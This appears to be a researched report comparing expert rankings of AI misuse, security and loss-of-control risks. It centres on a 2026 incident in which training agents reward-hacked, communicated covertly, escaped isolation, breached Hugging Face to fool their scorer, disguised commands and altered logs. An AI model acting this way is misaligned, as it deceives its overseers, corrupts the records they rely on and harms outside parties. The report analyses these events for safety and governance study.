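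The events of July 2026 also weaken the assumption that misalignment is a problem for later. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and they didn't need a scientific breakthrough to do it. OpenAI attributes much of their behaviour to reward hacking. About ten years ago, its researchers described a simple example, in which a program playing a boat-racing game repeatedly collected the same targets instead of finishing the race.

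OpenAI writes that it has found and fixed the vast majority of the reward hacks it has seen, yet reward hacking, an old problem, helped cause the breach. One explanation is that alignment takes a long time, which is a reason to start early. Another is that fixing individual cases doesn't solve the underlying problem, in which case the field needs different research as well as more of it. Some work can't start early, because nobody could have watched hundreds of agents recruit one another for an attack before agents were able to do so.

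How soon loss of control could become catastrophic is still a matter of judgement. In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra expects that within six months the best agents will be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. In her scenario, the hidden agents could then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring, while the company hands over more of its work to them and governments come to depend on the systems they control. To her, the breach feels "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover, compared with the reward hacks of half a year earlier. The percentage expresses her alarm rather than a measurement. People might also notice and intervene at several steps in her scenario, and each of these chances makes the full sequence less likely.

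Misuse hasn't become less urgent. In its technical report on the breach, OpenAI predicts that human attackers will deliberately build groups of agents like the ones that escaped, and calls this a credible threat in the near term. A single technical advance can therefore hasten both misuse and loss of control.

### Is robustness part of alignment?

A model that refuses to help with a weapon but complies when someone rewords the request isn't behaving as its developers intended. By the usual definition of alignment, that is an alignment failure, even though jailbreaks are classed as a problem of adversarial robustness. The definition is ambiguous here because it includes the intentions of both developers and users, and the model is doing what the user who reworded the request wants.

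One case in the July breach doesn't fit neatly under either security or alignment. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems when it wrote that it shouldn't do real harm to outside infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on. The effect was like that of a prompt injection, but no human attacker was involved. The agent's initial judgement was right, but it abandoned that judgement under pressure, so making it more robust would also have made it better aligned. OpenAI now trains its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, and treats this as alignment work.

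Robustness to persuasion would not have been enough to stop the agents that began the cheating. They mostly had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they looked for a way to cheat before there was any group to persuade them. A model that resists all persuasion may still have picked up a bad habit in training. Openness to other agents' opinions sometimes even helped. For example, when one agent suggested emailing a data owner to ask for access and invited the others to object, another agent rejected the idea as social engineering.

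A definition of alignment also shouldn't require complete robustness. If Vassilev is right that guardrails can't stop every attack, every language model would always be misaligned under that definition. It makes more sense to say that alignment requires some degree of robustness, which depends on what the system can do and who can reach it.

### Can society defend itself outside the model?

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a polite letter telling customers to confirm their bank details. The model has no way to distinguish the bank's request from a fraudster's. An email provider that sees ten thousand such letters sent from a new address has a much better chance of detecting fraud, and the bank can stop the payments. A good defence against this kind of misuse therefore belongs mostly outside the model. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of AI with electricity, which people made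 safer with fuses and wiring rules.

Schneier reaches a similar conclusion from a more pessimistic view. He considers all attempts at control futile, including kill switches, export controls, limits on who may use a model and a pause in research. Most apply only in one country, and most don't affect a model that people run on their own computers. He therefore wants the American government to make clear that it won't ban models with advanced hacking skills, so that defenders can use the best ones.

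Hugging Face's experience supports part of his case. When it tried to analyse the attack it had suffered, it could not use the leading American models because their safeguards blocked work on cyberattacks, so it turned to a Chinese model, GLM-5.2. This is a real problem, but a company could reduce it by giving trusted security teams special access, as some American companies already do.

But "futile" is too strong, because Schneier himself allows for a lead of a few months, and a rule that delays attackers that long can be worthwhile. After the breach, OpenAI also tested the safeguards around its models. In some conditions, models in the cyber test were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI designed that test itself, and the result doesn't help with open models, where Schneier's point is strongest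 because users can remove every safeguard.

Other harms may leave outside defences too little time to respond. A company can cancel a stolen password within minutes, but a new pathogen may infect thousands of people before a laboratory identifies it, and a vaccine takes far longer. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model matters more in that case. The time available in the Hugging Face breach was somewhere between these two cases. OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got in. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight, but there was probably time to act that nobody was using.

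### How the breach happened

In May 2026, OpenAI was training agents with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Some of the agents faced tasks that they couldn't complete without files from outside their isolated test computers. They began to leave notes for one another in a service that OpenAI provided for installing software. Agents also used the service to reach the internet, although OpenAI had forbidden internet access for many of these tasks.

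An internal team noticed some of this in late May. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call traced the activity to the agents but advised that the test didn't have to stop. After the agents overloaded the service on 4 July, security staff took it offline, blocked the routes they knew about and removed the exposed credentials. The people leading the response didn't realize that the agents had been communicating, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

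The next day, agents found another route to the internet and built a new message board. This is a small piece of evidence for Cotra's "losing battle", because OpenAI had closed the holes without changing the agents' behaviour. From 11 to 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and took credentials, private code and a limited amount of internal data. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it to the intrusion a day later and confirmed its agents' role on 21 July. According to 80,000 Hours, two other AI companies have since made disclosures.

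*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest outside account of what the agents were trying to do. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, but they expected the automated scorer to check how they got it. They attacked mainly to learn more about the scorer so that they could fool it.

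This makes the alignment failure more serious than if the agents had been searching for the answers. They were trying to deceive the system that judged them, and many joined in even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's scorer didn't make the check they were guarding against.

Some agents refused to take part, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical". Others risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. The investigators found that in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined, an agent had appeared to run one command while running another. OpenAI maintains that no such attempt it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors use, but Cotra writes that agents did alter parts of the logs she was reading. Whether the monitors' logs were affected matters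 for security as well as alignment, because monitoring works only if the record is accurate.

Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI, covered mostly a single week of activity, and had to let unreliable AI agents do much of the reading. OpenAI could remove non-public information, though the three write that they have noted any omission important to their conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. Wijk and colleagues didn't check OpenAI's own report.

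OpenAI's explanation covers both alignment and security. On alignment, training had rewarded some forms of cheating and unauthorised communication, and the agents rarely gave up. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. On security, the company had left an indirect path to the internet, switched off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and not run its monitoring on these tests.

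Success at either alignment or security would probably have prevented the breach. Agents that stopped when a task was impossible would have left the holes alone, and a truly isolated system would have kept agents that cheated from reaching Hugging Face. The breach can therefore be correctly described as a security failure or an alignment failure, and choosing between the two is mostly a choice about what to fix first.

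### How experts classified it

The experts who commented disagreed more about the remedy than about the facts. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to OpenAI / Hugging Face incident* collects comments from British specialists. Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, wrote about the lessons for governments and organisations. In an interview in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, explained why she thought the headlines about rogue machines were wrong.

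| Expert | What went wrong | What matters now |
|---|---|---|
| Oliver Buckley, Loughborough University | A system found a path to its goal that nobody had expected | Containment that doesn't depend on obedience |
| Konstantinos Gkoutzis, Imperial College London | A model gamed its test, and OpenAI failed to contain it | No priority stated |
| Junade Ali, Institution of Engineering and Technology | Poor isolation, and agents that take the easiest route without regard to ethics | Isolation, ethical reasoning built into models, and AI tools for defenders |
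| Andrew Soltan, University of Oxford | OpenAI had turned the safeguards off | Open models, whose users may strip the safeguards out |
| Moussouris | The model did what it was told, through unknown gaps | Systems to monitor and contain AI |
| Khlaaf | OpenAI neglected basic engineering | Accountability |
| Schneier | A major security failure by a system with an incompletely specified goal | The best AI for defenders |
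| Cotra | Agents had a strong motive to cheat | Models without that motive, and common rules that someone enforces |

Daniel Card of BCS, the British professional body for computing, declined to draw firm conclusions because so few technical details were available.

Buckley and Gkoutzis both deny that the AI "went rogue", but that is not a denial that it was misaligned. Gkoutzis calls the behaviour "specification gaming", in which a system satisfies the literal wording of its goal but not its purpose. Researchers count this as a standard form of misalignment. Khlaaf objects to describing machines as having autonomy or intent because it lets OpenAI avoid responsibility. Her objection doesn't rule out an alignment failure, because a system can act against its developers' intentions without having any of its own.

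Much in OpenAI's own account supports Khlaaf's main charge that basic precautions would have prevented the breach. Staff saw warning signs in May and let a test continue after an alarm in June. Her claim that such precautions could have "perfectly prevented" it is harder to assess, because the agents also used previously unknown software flaws. Complete isolation would have stopped the agents but made some of OpenAI's tests harder to run.

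Moussouris's claim that the model was "doing exactly what it was told" fits the evidence less well. OpenAI had asked the agents to attack particular pieces of test software, and some of them described the attack on Hugging Face as unauthorised. Schneier wrote that the model didn't understand the difference between solving the puzzle and stealing the answer. Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, also described a search for answers, a reasonable reading of OpenAI's first announcement. Schneier's wider point still holds once that reading is corrected. People can never list everything they don't want, so banning one kind of cheating leaves room for another.

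Others avoided choosing between security and alignment. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) focuses on the missed warnings. Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) uses a sociological term, "normal accident", for the kind of failure that complicated, tightly connected systems eventually produce.

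### Who changed their priorities

OpenAI changed how it described the event. It filed its first announcement, OpenAI (2026), under "Security" on 21 July and called the event a "security incident". By 26 August it was listing four patterns of misalignment alongside the missing safeguards, and its technical report had one chapter of lessons for security and another for alignment. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the event was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

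OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, kept its largest planned training run on hold and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. New training is supposed to reward agents for stopping when a task is broken, and stricter isolation and monitoring to catch those that don't. If a severe alarm sounds, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

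Cotra changed her mind about the facts of the breach. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately and wanted the answers, and she hadn't expected them to make sacrifices for one another or tamper with records. She now considers the breach far more severe than any earlier publicly known misalignment incident. That strengthened her case for work on agents' motives, but she doesn't say that she used to rank security higher. 80,000 Hours had already ranked loss of control first for ten years and saw the breach as confirming that ranking.

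OpenAI doesn't rank the fields in its response either. It describes the event as a "warning shot" and calls for continued investment in alignment, control and security together. It doesn't say how many people it moved or how it divided them between the fields, which would be better evidence of its priorities.

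## What futurists and foresight panels rank highest

Futurists tend to put human control over AI first, but they mean different things by it. In the Millennium Project's online survey at the end of 2023, the most popular rule was that a highly capable AI must not be able to disable its off-switch, and protection against tampering came close to the top. In an Elon University survey two years later, respondents worried most that people would gradually leave their decisions to AI, and protection against tampering was not on the list.

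A futurist here is someone who studies long-range change for a living and has often done no technical work on AI. Both organisations also invited engineers, lawyers, officials and philosophers, so their results reflect the views of mixed panels.

### Fifty-five AI experts and 22 questions

The Millennium Project, a Washington think tank with more than 70 local groups around the world, studies how governments could prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as a general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code and handle new problems about as well as people or better.

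The first phase of the study collected the views of 55 AGI experts from the United States, China, Britain, the European Union, Canada and Russia. According to *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (Heinonen and Pättikangas, 2023), some gave interviews and others sent written answers, and each chose which of the 22 questions to address. The answers therefore can't be used to produce a ranking. Sample questions from The Millennium Project (2023) include how to achieve alignment, what to do if alignment is impossible, and what enforcement powers a United Nations agency would need.

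Heinonen and Pättikangas list four key themes, none of which is security: the spontaneous emergence of a superintelligence, values and alignment, regulation, and control. The team drew on the experts' answers to write the proposals for its second phase, so those proposals were likely to favour control from the start.

### An off-switch first, proof of alignment much lower

The second phase was an online Delphi study that ran from 15 November to 31 December 2023. Participants could return as often as they liked, read one another's comments and change their answers until the deadline. The local groups recruited people, and The Millennium Project's *AGI global governance Real-Time Delphi* (2023) also invited anyone studying or working on the subject.

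The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) reports that 338 people from 65 countries signed in to its survey and 229 of them answered at least one question. The Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026) describes it as a survey of 335 people, which must include about a hundred who answered no questions.

Participants rated 41 possible requirements for civilian AGI on a scale that went up to 10. The Project spread these over six questions and reported the share of people who gave each requirement a 9 or a 10. Put into a single order, the main items on control, alignment and security come out like this:

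| Proposed requirement | What it mainly addresses | Rated 9 or 10 | Place of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AGI can't disable a human-controlled off-switch or block human intervention | Human control | 75% | 1st |
| An AGI must identify itself as AI | Deception | 74% | 2nd |
| No unauthorised person or machine can operate or change an AGI | System security and misuse | 73% | 3rd |
| People and automatic systems can turn off an AGI that breaks its rules | Human control | 70% | 4th |
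| No subliminal or psychological manipulation of people | Misuse or misalignment | 68% | 5th |
| Strict security, firewalls, secure infrastructure and staff vetting | System security | 59% | Joint 13th |
| Developers prove safety before they get a licence | Safety in general | 57% | Joint 15th |
| Developers show how they prevent deepfakes and disinformation | Misuse | 52% | Joint 19th |
| Proof of alignment with agreed international values | Alignment | 50% | 22nd |
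| Human supervision when an AGI improves or copies itself | Human control | 41% | Joint 29th |

Unauthorised use and tampering came within two points of the off-switch, so these participants took security almost as seriously as control. But they were rating only a narrow part of security, since none of the 41 requirements mentions jailbreaks, AI-assisted hacking or AI-designed weapons. One participant suggested in a comment that regulators should forbid an AGI to advise terrorists on biological weapons, but nobody could rate that idea because it wasn't on the list.

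Participants also rated control above alignment. Three-quarters gave top marks to a reliable way of stopping an AI system, while only half did so for proof that its values are right. The specialists in the RAND and Irregular study also gave high scores to projects that limit what an agent can do, whatever its goals. A working off-switch is useful even if alignment fails, which may be why people who disagree about other priorities support it.

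Doubts that alignment can be proven may also explain its lower score. One participant wrote that people can't prove such a thing even about one another, and another called provable AGI a fantasy. Someone who thinks alignment is essential but impossible to prove could reasonably have given the item a 5.

Participants' comments show that they used the scale in different ways. One liked the idea of governance software built into every AGI but gave it only a 7 because they thought it was unrealistic. Someone else could have used a 7 to mean "moderately important". Another participant gave a 10 to monitoring for early signs of superintelligence, partly because a high score would make people more likely to discuss it. The percentages therefore reflect feasibility and some tactical voting as well as importance. The research-funding survey measured feasibility separately.

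The ratings of two similar rules suggest how much the wording matters. Under one question, 74 per cent gave a 9 or 10 to the rule that an AGI must identify itself as AI, while under another, 60 per cent did so for a rule that it must label its output as coming from an AGI. The Project's summary merges the two into one recommendation. If such similar rules can be 14 points apart, the nine-point gap between strict security and proof of alignment is weak evidence that participants cared more about security.

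Participants were also self-selected. The published list includes a former Chilean energy minister, two science-fiction authors and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It also includes Jerome Glenn, who runs the Millennium Project, and five others who gave the Project as their affiliation, so some participants were rating proposals from an organisation they had ties to. But the panel was less Western than most in this field. About 60 per cent came from Europe or North America, compared with 79 per cent of those who gave a region in the MIT and Queensland study. Another 19 per cent came from Latin America, 17 per cent from Asia and only 3 per cent from Africa.

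### Who should hold the switch?

Technical surveys mostly cover what could go wrong or which research to fund. The Millennium Project also asked who should license an AGI, inspect it and punish its owners. The RAND and Irregular specialists also considered some policy, but their top choice was a deterrent for one country, the United States.

Participants rated the likely effectiveness of five international arrangements:

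| Arrangement | High or very high | Low or very low |
|---|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies and others, assisted by narrow AI systems that carry out its rules | 50% | 20% |
| A UN agency for AGI that shares work with existing UN and trade bodies | 46% | 24% |
| AGI that many developers create together and nobody owns | 45% | 25% |
| The most powerful AI chips in a few internationally supervised centres | 42% | 36% |
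| A UN agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 41% | 26% |

(The Project's summary gives 51 and 47 per cent for the first two because it adds rounded figures.)

No arrangement has clear majority support. A UN agency, which would concentrate authority, has almost equal support to an AGI without an owner, which would disperse it. The chip proposal is the most divisive. It would let inspectors see who trains the largest models, but critics replied that gaming computers can already run AI systems and that countries outside the treaty could build an AGI anyway.

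The main dispute was about enforcement. Sceptics pointed out that the UN hadn't stopped the spread of nuclear weapons or the use of land mines, which inspectors can at least see and count. According to The Millennium Project, most participants still thought the shared danger made some form of global governance necessary, with individual countries enforcing it. Some suggested models from other industries. In aviation, each country licenses its own pilots and mechanics under rules it coordinates with other countries. A drug company has to test its product before selling it and can lose its licence if harm appears later.

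One participant feared that compulsory registration would drive developers underground, and proposed rewarding those who accept monitoring with early access to the best chips. This incentive would help with companies that want to grow quickly, but it would do little about a government that builds an AGI in secret. One participant expected AGI to come first from unregulated military research, which the proposed licences wouldn't cover.

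Some of these AI controls would create new security problems. Participants warned that attackers could use an off-switch as a way in, and that stopping an AGI suddenly could be dangerous if a hospital depended on it. Supervised chip centres would attract hackers. Inspections of training data might expose weaknesses that a company had kept private, and criminals might bribe or threaten the people who operate the system. A dependable off-switch, the most popular item on the list, therefore also requires much of what is in 13th place, including vetted staff and secure infrastructure.

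Who decides whether to use the switch also matters. OpenAI could have stopped its agents' test after the alarm in June 2026 but let it continue. The Delphi participants rated technical ways to stop an AGI very highly, but only 47 per cent gave top marks to unannounced inspections by authorised outsiders, who might overrule a decision like OpenAI's.

The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* reports that the study led the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly to ask Glenn to form and chair an expert panel on AGI. Bengio and Russell were among the members.

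### Elon University's experts and the loss of human agency

Elon University in North Carolina has collected experts' predictions about digital life for more than twenty years. For the latest round, reported in *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, Anderson and Rainie (2026) invited more than 4,000 people between 26 December 2025 and 12 February 2026. They received 386 responses, about 250 with a written answer. They call this a non-scientific canvassing because they didn't draw a random sample. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements* explains that about half of those invited came from the university's earlier studies, and that invitees could pass the link to others. Of the 269 people who gave a location, 62 per cent were in North America.

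In the multiple-choice part, 82 per cent of respondents expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and key systems within ten years. Forty-five per cent thought most people would be only a little resilient, or not at all, in adjusting to it. Respondents raised the harms in their essays, which answered a broad question about how people and societies could cope with the change.

Anderson and Rainie report that the essayists worried most about the loss of human agency. The essayists fear that AI systems will choose what people read, predict what they do and make decisions about their jobs, loans and health care, until people have little say in their own lives. Their other main concerns include the collapse of a shared sense of reality, lost work and identity, new inequalities, too much trust in AI, and weaker social skills. Neither system security nor misuse is on the list.

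Loss of agency differs from loss of control as AI researchers use the term. Suppose a manager accepts every hiring recommendation from an AI because checking them is tedious. The system is working as its developers intended, nobody has attacked it, and the manager could switch it off at any time, but it is still making the decisions. Being able to switch it off doesn't help much when people gradually hand over decisions for convenience. The nearest risk in the MIT and Queensland study is overreliance on AI, which ranked much higher by concern than by severity.

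Anderson and Rainie's summary doesn't state how many essays raise each issue, so the space each issue gets in the full report is a rough substitute. The chapter on agency runs to 57 pages, the one on misinformation to 26 and the one on inequality to 23. Security and misuse have no chapter of their own. Outside the misinformation chapter and the two general chapters at the end, only three of about 180 essays have titles that clearly refer to deliberate harm. Mike Linksvayer of GitHub, a platform for sharing software, worries about "adversarial actors". The technologist Wedge Martin imagines clever people with "a spoonful of malice", and Guido van Rossum, the creator of the programming language Python, asks who is defending people from fraud.

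The editors filed these three essays under institutions, jobs and inequality. They also put two essays that raise fears about misaligned AI in the chapter on human agency. In one, David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, wrote that reducing the risk of extinction should be "an overriding priority". In the other, a former OpenAI employee warned that alignment methods don't work completely. The chapter headings therefore don't show that some respondents share the alignment researchers' main fear.

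Misuse also comes up more often than the titles suggest. James Hutson of Lindenwood University mentions fraud with synthetic identities in an essay whose title is about unemployment. Anderson and Rainie used language models to suggest broad themes and help organise the essays, but say they made the final choices themselves. The result is an informed summary of 300 pages of opinion, but it can't show what share of respondents would have put agency above security if asked to choose.

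The questions probably steered respondents away from security as well. The essay prompt asked about the cognitive, emotional, social and ethical capacities that people need. Respondents had also considered eight kinds of resilience, such as emotional steadiness, a sense of purpose and the ability to change careers. None of the eight dealt with attacks on AI systems. The Imagining the Digital Future Center acknowledges that this list may have been on respondents' minds as they wrote. In 2014, the university and the Pew Research Center asked about cyberattacks directly, and the resulting report described them in its title as "likely to increase".

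### Three futurists in their own words

Well-known futurists who replied to the same canvassing, in writing rather than in interviews, named quite different priorities in the winter of 2025–26.

Glenn wants work on international agreements about AGI to begin immediately. He gave his reasons in an earlier paper for the European Commission, *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, where he argues that the initial conditions for AGI will determine whether a later superintelligence benefits humanity, and that only a global system of governance can enforce good conditions. He sees alignment and governance as parts of one task that must be finished before the first AGI arrives.

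Roger Spitz, who heads the Disruptive Futures Institute in San Francisco, thinks the existential danger may come from people who depend on systems they don't understand. He calls this "superstupidity". His priority is keeping people involved in decisions, which would remain urgent even if AI stopped improving.

Gerd Leonhard, a futurist in Zurich, expects most people to hand over their thinking and their social lives to AI, which would give control to autocrats. "Democracy will die under these circumstances," he writes. He worries partly about misuse, because a ruler would exploit this dependence, but the defence he implies depends on people's habits rather than the security of the model.

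All three are concerned with who makes decisions once AI is everywhere. Only Glenn's answer depends on AGI, which doesn't exist yet, and none of the three ranks stolen weights or jailbreaks first. Even if all their warnings are right, a treaty limiting AGI would be hard to enforce if anyone could steal an AGI system.

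## How the choice of respondents and categories changes the ranking

A survey's ranking of dangers depends on who answers and on how the organisers categorise the dangers. Two surveys that use different categories can put different dangers first even when their respondents hold the same opinions. In the survey of over 4,000 AI researchers, malicious use is the most common worry and "alignment and control" ranks joint ninth. If the coders had put every answer about AI escaping human control into one category, that category might have ranked first. Timing also matters, and almost all the main studies had collected their answers before anyone outside OpenAI knew that its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026.

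### Tool or agent

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field traced part of this disagreement to two views of what AI is. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from ERA, the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study.

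Participants rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Answers to these five were closely linked:

| Statement | All who agree | Safety researchers (average) | Academics (average) | Industry (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
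| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

People who thought catastrophic risks were overstated also tended to hold what Field calls the "controllable tool" view, that AI would remain a tool and someone could always switch it off. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view expected advanced systems to try to preserve themselves, and wanted researchers to worry about catastrophe.

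In the sample, 77 per cent of experts agreed that researchers should be concerned, and 43 per cent agreed that the risks are overstated. These shares add up to 120 per cent, so at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements.

The two views matter for rankings because people can misuse AI even if it is only a tool. An expert who thinks AI will never have goals of its own has little reason to rank loss of control near the top, but can still fear criminals misusing it. This is an inference, because Field didn't ask participants to rank the two dangers, though one wrote that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations" rather than evil AI.

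A different mix of respondents can reverse a result. Field's participants leaned very slightly towards calling catastrophic risks overstated, averaging 3.13 where 3 is neutral. If half the panel had been academics and half safety researchers, with each group's opinions unchanged, the average would have been 2.42, on the other side of neutral.

That calculation almost certainly depends on only seven safety researchers, since every average for them is a multiple of one-seventh (1.57 is 11 ÷ 7, for example). A group that small, mostly from one fellowship, can't represent the field, though its averages differ greatly from the academics'.

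### Does unfamiliarity explain the sceptics?

Field also asked how well participants knew certain ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract says that only 21 per cent had heard of it, which doesn't match its own results.)

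Participants who knew less about AI safety concepts were less concerned. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", methods for supervising AI that is more capable than people, 15 per cent thought that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was only 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that answer.

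Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. The figures fit equally well with the opposite explanation, that people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about instrumental convergence. Field's experiment gives the first explanation little support. Participants read a short text, such as an excerpt by Stuart Russell on alignment or a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk, and then rated the statements again. Their opinions barely moved, whichever text they read. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, though, and it may take a course or a job in the field to change someone's view.

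### People who work on existential risk

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, an interviewer spoke to AI safety researchers between March 2023 and February 2024. The researchers' most common explanation of how AI could cause an existential disaster involved unaligned AI. This might suggest that the field's leaders would most want more money for alignment.

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees whether the field should put more or fewer resources into addressing various dangers. Of the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, 43 (73 per cent) wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize lasting power, for instance by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. This is a form of misuse, though by rulers or officials rather than hackers. The average answer for a takeover by misaligned AI was −0.14 on a scale from −2 (much less)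 to +2 (much more).

The attendees still feared AI, and their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25 per cent. Someone who thinks misaligned AI is the greatest danger could still answer "less" if many people already work on the problem. Attendees who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources for work on misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned towards fewer.

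Attendees could also pick up to three kinds of work that they thought most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance were among the most popular choices. Only 15 per cent, about nine people, picked technical AI safety research, which came tenth of 14. One respondent saw information security, together with biological and nuclear security, as the way to avoid a takeover.

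A critic of the survey objected that the organisers had invited people with a similar outlook and circulated memos that argued for giving human takeover more attention. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. The question was also ambiguous about whether the budget was fixed. Attendees who assumed it was had to take money from one danger to give it to another, while those who assumed it would grow could answer "more" to everything. An average of −0.14 is too close to zero to show that the group wanted to cut alignment work.

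### People who work on national security

American security officials put misuse much further ahead. For the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 national security practitioners. Seventy-two per cent put adversarial misuse among the three greatest AI threats to the United States, and automated disinformation came second. The respondents included retired generals and former senior directors of the National Security Council, according to the institute's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*. They have spent their careers thinking about adversaries, and the question was about threats to one country.

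Many of these respondents also take loss of control seriously. A third expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain control. Forty per cent saw at least a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing ten million or more people by 2050. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that, of those who answered both questions, 61 per cent put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would accept to maintain American leadership in AI.

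When asked about cyberattacks, the respondents disagreed about whether operators could regain control of a rogue AI. Forty-eight per cent said it depended entirely on how the operators had set up the system, 28 per cent were somewhat confident that they could, and nobody was highly confident. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the survey, but that agenda gave it no obvious reason to want misuse ranked first.

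### China and the West

Respondents' nationality may also change the ranking, but the evidence on China is conflicting and comes from interviews, official documents, and surveys of students and others.

Some evidence suggests that experts in China would rank loss of control low. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers, several of whom knew China's AI community. They reported widespread doubt there about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster. A Chinese professor described the country's AI companies as "very application oriented". Several European participants reported similar doubts, so the real contrast may be between Silicon Valley and other places.

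Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, found that 80 per cent of 1,028 students at two leading Beijing universities expected AI to do more good than harm. In *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), which compares people in China and Germany, every Chinese participant who rated misuse by criminals gave it the highest possible risk score, while AI surpassing human intelligence scored 40 per cent. This contrast fits a view of AI as a tool, but the unanimous score for misuse suggests that very few people rated it.

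The experts behind China's official guidance sound more worried about loss of control. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, read a framework that the country's most influential AI standards body released in September 2025 as showing growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) had already found that Chinese documents and statements included concerns about deception and self-replication, and that an influential minority of scholars feared existential risk. In Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a participant in talks between the two countries observed that many experts on both sides share similar concerns. People who join such talks are probably more worried than their colleagues.

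None of this provides a ranking by Chinese experts that can be compared with a Western one. The survey of over 4,000 researchers doesn't either, since few of them worked in China and the questionnaire was only in English. Translating the questionnaire would create another problem, because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, which Western surveys try to separate.

### Merging and splitting the same answers

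Regrouping the worries that O'Donovan and colleagues collected can greatly change the gaps between categories, even though the answers stay the same. Malicious use (10.6 per cent) leads misinformation (8.8 per cent) by 1.8 points. If each answer had only one code, merging malicious use with "misuse" (9.9 per cent) would give 20.5 per cent and widen the lead to 11.7 points.

But 20.5 per cent is a maximum, because an answer could have up to three codes and so be counted more than once. O'Donovan and colleagues report that nearly 25 per cent of answers mentioned at least one of malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use. The separate figures for these four add up to 26.8 per cent, so double counting accounts for about two points. The merged category's true share is therefore at least about 18 per cent, which still puts it far ahead.

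Alignment suffers from the opposite effect, because the coders spread related answers over five categories. The largest, alignment and control, has 4.0 per cent and all five together have up to 12 per cent, so the order depends on which subject gets merged:

| Way of counting | Misuse | Alignment and loss of control | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 10.6% | 4.0% | Malicious use |
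| Merge misuse only | About 18 to 20.5% | 4.0% | Misuse |
| Merge alignment only | 10.6% | Up to 12% | Possibly alignment |
| Merge both | About 18 to 20.5% | Up to 12% | Misuse |

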